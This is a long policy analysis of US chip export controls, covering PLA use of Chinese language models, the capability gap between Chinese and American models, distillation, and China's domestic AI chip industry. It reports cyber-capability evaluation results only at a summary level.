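In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 H100s to support work with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The work was on electromagnetic and infrared characterisation, which probably means modelling how objects reflect radar and give off heat. McFaul and Bresnick published the request but not the laboratory's reasons for choosing 16.

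The laboratory didn't need 16 chips just to run the models. DeepSeek-70B has 70 billion parameters, so at two bytes each it takes up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold DeepSeek-70B with 20 gigabytes to spare, enough for about ten conversations at two gigabytes each. Qwen-32B needs 64 gigabytes and fits on a third chip. Engineers can also store the parameters less precisely, at one byte each. DeepSeek-70B would then fit on a single H100, though it might lose a little accuracy.

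Further training takes much more memory. The software has to store each parameter and its latest correction, at two bytes each. A common method also keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past corrections, which add 12 bytes. The total is 16 bytes per parameter:

70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to retrain every parameter of the larger model. Two such servers, with 16 chips, have 1,280 gigabytes, which is just enough. The laboratory therefore quite likely wanted to adapt DeepSeek-70B to its own data, though it may simply have wanted to serve more users or run simulations faster. An engineer can also adapt a model by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, which might take only three or four H100s.

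If the laboratory did retrain the whole model, it wouldn't take long. Training on 100 million words (about a thousand books) would require 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, at six operations per parameter per word. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would finish in under two hours. The same chips would need more than 31 years to train the model from scratch on 15 trillion words. The laboratory avoids nearly all of that time because another developer has already trained the model on a very large cluster.

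In this case, an American company probably trained the original model. By May 2025 DeepSeek had published one model with exactly 70 billion parameters, which it made by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from its own R1 model. Meta had trained Llama in the United States and published it for anyone to download. So one of the clearest examples of the indirect route started with chips that no export control would have affected.

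The laboratory could also have managed without H100s. Running a model depends mostly on memory speed, and two H20s would read DeepSeek-70B from memory in 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for two H100s and about 22 for two of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Chinese companies had legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. The H100 is better for further training because the H20 calculates only about 15% as fast, but 16 H20s would still finish in a little over 12 hours. The H100's advantage would be much larger in 64-bit simulation, where the H20 performs only about one trillion operations a second.

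Nobody has published evidence that the laboratory received the chips.

### Could the PLA manage with other chips?

Sceptics can use these numbers to argue against the controls. Even a million agents would need only 16,200 chips, about 1% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The PLA might need two Ascends to replace each H200, which would bring the share to about 2%. Epoch also estimates that smugglers have moved far more computing power than that into China. If chips run short, Beijing can supply the military first, so that shoppers and games companies bear the shortage.

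The sceptic also argues that published models reach the PLA whatever Washington does about chips. Copying a file is much easier than smuggling a server. The Llama example shows that the PLA can benefit from American models too. The House committees want the United States to build a competitor to cheap Chinese models, but if an American company publishes such a model for anyone to download, the PLA can download it as well.

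The sceptic is mostly right about the supply of chips. The PLA needs so few chips for translation, document search, cyber training and adapting existing models that controls can raise its costs and cause delays but probably can't stop it.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that if a shortage of computing power slows Chinese developers, it also slows the PLA, which can adopt only what civilian companies have built. Open releases strengthen this argument in one way, because they give the PLA any improvement in civilian models immediately and for free.

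The PLA's own experts give some reason to think better models would matter. Jamestown reports their complaints that DeepSeek's models can give unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and that response times fluctuate. Better models could help with the first problem and more computing power with the second. More chips would not fix the other complaints, which are about data leaks and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions. The experts aren't always reliable on technical points. For example, some at an army academy described V3 as a compact alternative to the enormous R1, but both have 671 billion parameters.

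How much a delay hurts the PLA depends on the task. A model from 2024 already translates Ukrainian documents well enough for an intelligence analyst, so getting a better translator eight months late would matter little. Delay matters more in cyber operations, because a weakness that an attacker finds today may be gone once defenders update their software. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest published model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. The developer rated it about equal to Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous to release widely five months earlier. The committee also cites reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Nobody has linked that attack to the PLA, but it suggests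 that such models are already useful in real attacks.

Zhipu's result is also some evidence against the controls. The company has been on the Entity List, yet it produced a model about five months behind an American one in the area where delay matters most. Unlimited Nvidia chips might have made it faster, or something else, such as data or staff, might have been the constraint. The military case for slowing civilian AI depends heavily on how much difference the chips would have made.

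Computing power can also help the PLA by making large-scale use of AI affordable. If Chinese companies have plenty of chips, a contractor can rent thousands for a month, try ten versions of a system and keep the best. If chips are scarce, the PLA can still run its trials but may have to choose which to expand. This argument is more plausible for agents and large simulations than for anything the PLA has publicly ordered so far.

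### Trials, purchases and systems in use

Much of the alarm about Chinese military AI comes from treating a research paper, a contract and a working weapon as the same kind of evidence.

There is clear evidence that Chinese military researchers are experimenting with civilian AI. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents with help from the Jamestown Foundation and found military-linked researchers using distillation for many purposes. One group from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit wrote that it had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that the new model could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition program on tactical hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. The simulation does not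 show whether the program could recognise a real ship in bad weather while an enemy jams the sensors.

Award notices are good evidence of purchases, but they cover many kinds of AI, and most of the published requests for particular language models are purchase notices. Probasco and colleagues studied such requests and could not tell whether the projects had produced anything that worked. The small budgets suggest that the PLA expects many of the projects to fail.

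Evidence of actual military use is the scarcest kind. Sichuan Tengden, a company without declared state ownership, sold its TB-001 drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases in which such a company supplied the PLA with a complete military system. The sale shows that military-civil fusion can put equipment into service, but it isn't evidence about language models. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, part of a state-owned aircraft manufacturer, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. The institute develops weapons, but the team was apparently using DeepSeek for research rather than inside an aircraft.

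The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and Jamestown described its adoption as "nascent" in October 2025. The PLA would be unlikely to announce that a language model had helped it break into a foreign network, so some systems may be in use without public evidence.

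## What the controls have done to Chinese AI models

The PLA gets its best AI models from civilian developers, so the controls hold back its work with those models only if they hold back the developers. The size of that effect can only be estimated, because it depends on what those companies would have built if Nvidia had been free to sell to them since 2022.

### Why the gap can't answer the question alone

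The gap between the best Chinese and American AI models does not by itself measure the effect of the controls. If the gap were four months, the controls would be responsible for all of it only if Chinese developers would have drawn level with unrestricted chips. They might have been four months behind anyway because they have less money, in which case the controls would have had no effect on the gap.

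AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. A company that pays 60% more gets 62.5% as much computing power on a fixed budget (1 ÷ 1.6).

Data from Epoch AI can be used to roughly convert a shortfall in computing power into a delay. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though Epoch labels that number speculative. This is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 1.6-fold in about four months. The delay in what a model can do would be shorter, because developers also learn to get more from each operation. If that efficiency triples every year, a 1.6-fold shortfall means a delay of a little over two months.

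This calculation takes budgets as given, but budgets account for most of the difference. According to AI Futures Project, public reports suggest that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. If they also paid 1.6 times as much for the same computing power, American companies would end up with 6.4 times as much of it, close to the sevenfold lead that the China analyst Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. If Chinese companies spend less because they earn less, the controls explain only a small part of that lead. But the controls can also reduce spending by preventing companies from buying the chips they want. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than $35 billion worth of Nvidia's weaker, unrestricted cards, so at least some of the spending gap is probably an effect of the controls.

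### How far behind Chinese models are

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters. The leading American models are proprietary, and customers can use them only through a service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between the two groups in days. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the model's release and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on the Progress Index, the testing company Artificial Analysis's common scale for models of different ages.

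Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag is only 52 days if counted to 23 October, when customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service. Raschka points out that American companies may also have had models at this level long before releasing them.

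Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index gives a less flattering picture of Chinese models, and a much less stable one.

| Date in 2026 | Version of the index | Best Chinese score | Best American score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 4.3 | 44 (open-weight models only) | 53 | 9 |
| 23 October | 4.3 | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Late October | 5 | 46 | 58 | 12 |
| 8 December | 5 | 47 | 65 | 18 |

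The September scores come from a copy of Artificial Analysis's announcement in The Code, and the 23 October scores come from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The last two rows come from 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on how all of the country's models fell out of the top ten.

The gap grew from 3 points to 12 within days, probably in large part because Artificial Analysis changed the test. In version 5, 60% of the score comes from questions or answers that are not public, up from 45%, and 55% comes from four complex tasks for AI agents. Chinese models did badly on some of the new material. In a test of independent scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 13%. The gap later grew from 12 points to 18 with no change to the test, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new models in November.

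Public tests tend to overstate a model's ability if its developer has trained it on the questions, deliberately or by accident. An earlier comparison of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Raschka's lag and the 18-point gap also respond differently to new releases. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, but the lag in days grows only as time passes without a comparable Chinese model.

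Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its own tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June on three new practice networks. Kimi was released in October, so it lagged by about four months. The institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months in July and six to ten months for most of 2025. Dan Wang puts the general American lead at six to nine months.

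Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones have changed over time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in May 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but by Epoch's measure it didn't. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. That spring, Epoch found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models.

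### Evidence of a shortage

Developers' own statements are the most direct evidence that chips are scarce. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In February 2025, after its R1 model suddenly became popular, DeepSeek stopped letting software developers add credit to their accounts because it was short of servers. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in Beijing in January 2026 that meeting existing commitments used up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a vast amount to research.

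Executives have a motive to blame Washington for their own shortcomings, but admitting a shortage is bad for business. The DeepSeek episode is weaker evidence than it looks, since almost any company would struggle with a surge like that, and OpenAI has also limited use at busy times. Lin's complaint is more telling because Lin explains how a shortage slows research. Chips being used to serve customers can't also run experiments.

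Some releases have been late, and others may be. Moonshot expects a longer wait between major models if it loses its foreign data centres, and new American limits on renting may delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a lull from late July to late October 2026, when Chinese companies released light, cheap models but no flagships. A chip shortage could explain the lull, but so could better American defences against distillation or the ordinary timing of large projects.

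Blablová and Rahman write in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips for training. Nvidia's chips are scarce and expensive, and Beijing is pushing domestic ones, so these companies would presumably have switched by now if they could get enough Chinese chips that worked as well.

### More from fewer chips

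Chinese developers have continued building models partly with chips they bought legally before new rules restricted them, such as the H800 and the H20, and partly with chips located abroad. They also need less computing power than one might expect. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI used nearly 90 times as many for Grok 3 a month later, and the two models got almost the same score on Epoch's index of capabilities. xAI may have been unusually inefficient, but Alibaba also did well against an efficient American model. It trained a Qwen3 model in July 2025 with about as many operations as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, and the Qwen3 model scored 145 to OpenAI's 140.

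Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows where some of the savings come from. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion for each word, which makes the calculation about 27 times smaller than using them all. In the usual design, a model compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In some layers, K3.1 Pro compares each word with only a selection of the others. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training K3 rather than starting from scratch, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

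The chip shortage may have encouraged some of this efficiency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese research to both industry constraints and Beijing's policies. However, American companies can read the published methods and apply them with far more chips, so efficiency makes Chinese models better than their computing power would suggest but does not necessarily narrow the gap with American models.

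### Distillation

A developer that distils a rival's stronger model sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model on them. The rival has already done the long trial and error that made those answers good.

This takes very little computing power. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, costs $10 per million word fragments of output, so a billion fragments of answers would cost about $10,000. Training a model the size of K3.1 Pro on them would take

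6 × 104 billion × 1 billion = 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations

or the equivalent of 18 days' work for a single H200 at 40% of its peak speed. Training a large model from scratch takes hundreds of thousands of such chip-days. Distillation can't replace that first stage, because the student has to be a capable model already, but it can save a good deal of the expensive refinement that follows.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms also help supply the training data.

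Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's improvement. A company representative attributed it to original changes to the model's architecture, and 佘 lists four of them, including a new way to correct parameters during training.

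佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro's improvement after American companies had tightened their defences refutes the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation. This is some evidence, but Moonshot could have collected answers before then and used them in later training. Its architectural work doesn't settle the question either, since a company can invent a better architecture and still distil a rival's answers into it. Reuters quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better, because distillation alone would not explain how K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October when Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53.

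For the chip controls, distillation works like an import of computing power that no customs officer can see.

### Does a strong Chinese model prove that the controls failed?

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 prompted headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had overtaken one of Anthropic's best models in a popular ranking of text answers and cost 40% less.

A week later, British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 had caught up in conversation, but the tests showed it was still well behind in hacking, a skill with obvious military uses. In tests on 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, the best American models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated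 attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Even if a Chinese model matched American models at everything, that wouldn't prove the export controls had failed, because its developer might have done better with more chips. The developer might also have used chips it bought legally or rented abroad. That would show that the controls had gaps, but not that a real chip shortage would be harmless.

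Critics of the controls can make a better argument from the same models. According to a December estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, which 虎嗅网 cites, OpenAI and Anthropic each have more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. That may be too high, because the figure it uses for OpenAI is well above Epoch's, but nobody doubts that the ratio is large. If such an advantage produces a lead of only a few months, taking away some of China's remaining chips may not lengthen that lead much.

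Extra chips may soon improve AI models more than they used to. Feith, a former American official, told Congress in June 2026 that developers need computing power to run more experiments as well as to train larger models. At OpenAI, AI agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 in May, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). If those agents speed up research, a company with more chips will improve its models faster and may pull further ahead. The American gains of November are consistent with this, but a few weeks of releases are too little evidence to establish it.

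### Does the remaining gap prove that they worked?

American companies have other advantages. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports Stanford University figures showing that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, though including state funding would reduce it. Dan Wang says American companies also earn far more from their models and use the money to hire talented researchers, many of them from China. Some of those researchers come for the computing power, so the controls may account for part of the difference in talent.

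Companies that can buy any chip they like also fall behind. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders on 3 December, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi. The French company Mistral released a model in May 2025 that scored 135 on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek's R1 had already scored 139 in January. Neither company shows exactly how Moonshot would perform without chip controls. Amazon, for example, may not have put its best people or most of its chips into Ergo. But the fact that firms with unrestricted access to chips lag further is a reason to doubt that the controls explain the whole Chinese lag.

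The timing is weak evidence for the claim. The controls on chips for Chinese buyers became stricter between 2022 and 2025, yet by most measures the gap narrowed into the middle of 2026. It widened again in the autumn, but the new limits on remote access took effect only on 19 November, too late to have much effect on the models in the December ranking. American companies were also making distillation harder in the same months, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two pressures as arriving together. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. If that happens, it will be hard to tell how much of the lag is due to chips.

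The direct evidence of shortage therefore supports the controls better than the gap does, and it makes a delay likely. A few months seems a reasonable guess, given the cost estimate and the statements by Lin and Moonshot, but the evidence would also fit several weeks or most of a year.

### Training a model and putting it to use

A developer trains a flagship model once and can wait for the result, but serving the model takes chips continuously, and more of them as users increase. A company with limited chips can concentrate them on one training run and produce an excellent model that it can't offer to many people.

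RAND argued in 2025 that the American advantage lay in the total capacity to run AI across an economy, which similar test scores between American and Chinese models did not capture. This advantage matters more if, as Chan told the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026, Chinese policymakers care less about being first to build human-level AI than about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices.

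Prices give some sign that Chinese AI companies are short of chips. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task, $0.94 against $2.75. By December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. A company that is short of chips has reason to charge more, and older chips cost more to run per answer. But cost per task also depends on how much text a model produces, so GLM-5.4 may cost more just because it writes more. One expensive model is also weak evidence about a whole industry.

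The chip shortage in China hardly limits the use of Chinese models elsewhere. Anyone outside China can download an open-weight model and run it on Nvidia's newest chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that by hosting these models, American cloud companies help their Chinese rivals spread. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on a single server with eight B300s, which an American hospital can buy freely. A Chinese hospital that wanted its own copy would need two servers with eight H20s each, and would have very little memory left for serving users.

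## What the controls have done to China's chip industry

Chinese developers would need Nvidia much less if Chinese factories could make enough good AI chips. American limits on Nvidia's sales leave Chinese chipmakers with more customers, but American limits on factory equipment and memory make it harder to supply those customers.

### What limits Chinese chips

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines, so more transistors fit on each chip. The best factories use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that produce it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

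Chinese factories use older machines and expose the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Each extra pass takes time and can misalign the patterns. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that equipment controls have effectively kept China from going beyond the 7-nanometre generation. TSMC began mass-producing chips of that generation in 2018 and makes the H200 with a later one. Huawei hopes to get round this limit by stacking circuits instead of shrinking them. It says its chips will match the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031, according to Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026).

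Factories also lose chips to defects. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating), then

share of working dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

where e is about 2.718. A standard wafer has room for about 90 dies of 600 square millimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 55% of them would work, or about 49. With 0.3 defects, only 17% would work, or about 15. Introl's estimate that 5% to 20% of Ascend processors work would correspond to between 0.27 and 0.5 defects. Real factories do somewhat better than the formula because designers include spare circuits and switch off damaged ones.

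Smaller dies raise yields considerably. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would produce about 80 working dies of 300 square millimetres, enough for 40 chips with two dies each, as in Huawei's Ascend 950.

A working processor still needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies joined by thousands of tiny wires. SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, and BIS restricted sales to China in December 2024. China's memory companies had a record year in 2026, but none was making high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping chips with high-bandwidth memory of its own, but nobody had publicly identified the manufacturer. Epoch AI's estimate that 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory is therefore hard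 to check. The memory could come from a factory that Huawei hasn't disclosed, or contain foreign dies.

*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective customers for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own memory. Chinese customers face the same American restriction as Huawei, so the request suggests Huawei does not expect to find enough memory itself.

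Huawei is also designing a replacement, which its researchers will present at a conference in February 2027. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says the design packs data connections twice as densely as the South Korean companies' current products. Peddie gives its width as 4,096 bits, twice that of the newest standard memory. A 2,048-bit stack delivers 2,048 gigabytes a second when each connection carries 8 billion bits a second. Huawei's design could deliver the same with only 4 billion bits a second per connection, which would suit a factory that can't make the fastest memory.

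The design would require Huawei to bond five whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks, though, so it couldn't discard bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the stacks would have five working dies (0.9⁵). A conference paper also doesn't show that any factory can make the memory in quantity.

Software limits Chinese chips most in training. Suppose each chip in a cluster of 10,000 fails once every five years on average. One of them will then fail about every four and a half hours, and the software has to detect the failure, replace the chip and restart from the last saved copy. Nvidia's customers have spent years fixing such problems. A company that runs a finished model can send the user's request to another server when a chip fails, so Chinese chips are easier to adopt for that work. In July 2026 DIGITIMES summed up the position in a headline, *China's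 AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

The table uses total processing performance to compare calculation speed. The last column shows how long each chip takes to read a 70-gigabyte model from memory once, which it must do for each word it generates.

| Chip | Calculation speed (H200 = 1) | Memory (gigabytes) | Time to read the model (thousandths of a second) |
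|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 3.54 | 288 | 9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 141 | 15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 128 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 144 | 17.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 128 | 44 |

The 950DT runs models at close to the H200's speed, but Huawei can make only as many as its supply of fast memory allows. The 950PR uses slower memory and takes about three times as long as the H200. Both 950 chips calculate more slowly than the older 910C. Huawei may have accepted the slower calculation so that Chinese factories could produce more chips.

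Huawei compensates by linking many chips into one system. A system it introduced in 2025 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, which together have the peak calculation speed of about 300 H200s, but it uses much more electricity than a comparable Nvidia system for the same work. China's government has helped with that cost by offering energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that buy domestic chips, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*.

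### How far Nvidia's share has fallen

The figures often given for the fall in Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market, from 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, come from different sources, and the 2022 date is wrong.

The 95% figure comes from Jensen Huang, who told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that Nvidia's share had been nearly that high at the start of the Biden administration in January 2021 (SpaceDaily, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). Axios (2025) also reports that he dated it to "four years ago". Huang used the figure to argue that the controls had failed, and neither article explains how he measured the market. Tom's Hardware later described it as a claimed peak "in 2022" and reported it alongside the 55% figure from the market-research firm IDC.

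| Period | Nvidia's share | Source | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | nearly 95% | Jensen Huang | Not defined |
| 2024 | about 66% | Bernstein | AI chips |
| 2025 | about 54% | Bernstein | AI chips |
| 2025 | 55% | IDC | 2.2 million of about 4 million AI cards shipped |
| October 2025 | 0% | Jensen Huang | Not defined |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC | 678,000 AI chips shipped |

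The Bernstein figures are in TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), and IDC's figures for 2025 are in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Huang's 0% figure is in SlashGear's *Nvidia's Market Share Plummeted In China*.

IDC's numbers are the best evidence of a large fall in Nvidia's shipments to China, because they come from one firm counting shipments. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 44% fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That implies Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025 and, since it shipped 2.2 million that year, about a million in the second half. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. To reach the 1.5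 million that Epoch expects for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

It is less clear what Nvidia was still selling. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, notes that IDC doesn't list the products in Nvidia's 34% share or say whether they include the B200 and B300. Very few licensed H200s had reached China by the end of June, so most of the 678,000 were probably weaker cards that need no licence, leftover stock, or chips that came by unofficial routes.

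That may explain why Brookings wrote in June 2026 that American companies had "exactly zero" of the Chinese market. The claim is nearly right if Brookings and Huang meant new legal sales of powerful chips, but it is badly wrong about AI chips as a whole.

IDC also counts chips without adjusting for their computing power, so 100,000 Ascend 950PRs add as much to Huawei's share as 100,000 B300s would add to Nvidia's.

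### Did the forecasts hold up?

The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese companies would supply 50% of China's AI chips in 2026, a figure CSIS cites. DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026) reports a similar forecast from material Goldman Sachs compiled in July.

The projection was probably too low, judging by IDC's count. Huawei had 28% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head together had another 19%. That 47% total excludes six smaller Chinese suppliers that IDC also tracks. If AMD kept the 4% it had in 2025, Chinese companies had about 62% in all.

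In May 2025, TrendForce forecast that local suppliers would have a 40% share of the chips in China's AI server market that year, according to SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025). IDC later counted 41%.

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published in August, forecasts a domestic share of nearly 90% for "high-end" chips only. If those are the 750,000 Ascends with fast memory in Epoch's estimate for 2026 and the roughly 90,000 H200s delivered by the autumn, the domestic share would be 89%. Adding smuggled chips at the 2025 rate, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, would cut it to 57%. The forecast can therefore be about right for the legal market and still greatly understate how many American chips China gets.

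The H200 probably accounts for part of the change in outlook. The title of TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2026), published in January, shows that the firm then expected cloud companies and server makers to actively buy the chip. By August, TrendForce considered successful shipments highly uncertain, mostly because of decisions in Beijing. Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% in 2026 was too low, at least by IDC's count.

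### Beijing's restraint on imports

China's government uses its own spending to influence what companies buy. In 2025 local governments sped up construction of AI data centres, and Khaleej Times reports that many of these projects came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese". According to CSIS, the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

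Chinese officials have also used security warnings against Nvidia. In July 2025, just after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors", or hidden ways to control the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. American lawmakers had proposed mandatory location checks for chips two months earlier, which made the suspicion easier to defend. Brookings says the authorities then told AI companies not to buy the H20, and that Nvidia stopped making it.

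The H200 met similar resistance. Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). According to CSIS, Chinese officials have encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and plan to cap the total number they may import. Beijing has since let in some H200s while hundreds of thousands reportedly wait in Hong Kong, so it appears to be rationing the chips rather than banning them.

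China gives up a lot of computing power when it refuses chips that would help its AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Beijing has reason to distrust the supply of American chips, and Brookings argues that Chinese officials learned this from the H20. Within about a year, Washington allowed sales of the H20 to China, blocked them and allowed them again. A Chinese company that built its services around the H200 could lose access in the same way.

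Individual companies also have little reason to help build up a domestic industry, since each is better off buying the best chip available. But if they all do that, Huawei loses the users who would find the faults in its software, and every company remains dependent on Nvidia. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, warns that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of domestic chips and give companies less incentive to adapt their software to them. Some of the internet companies also worry about relying on Huawei because it competes with them in cloud computing and AI.

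Brookings compares the policy with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s Beijing kept both out of domestic payments, though their networks were better than the local one, UnionPay. Merchants put up with worse service while UnionPay improved. China lost a World Trade Organization case over the exclusion in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024, by which time UnionPay was as good.

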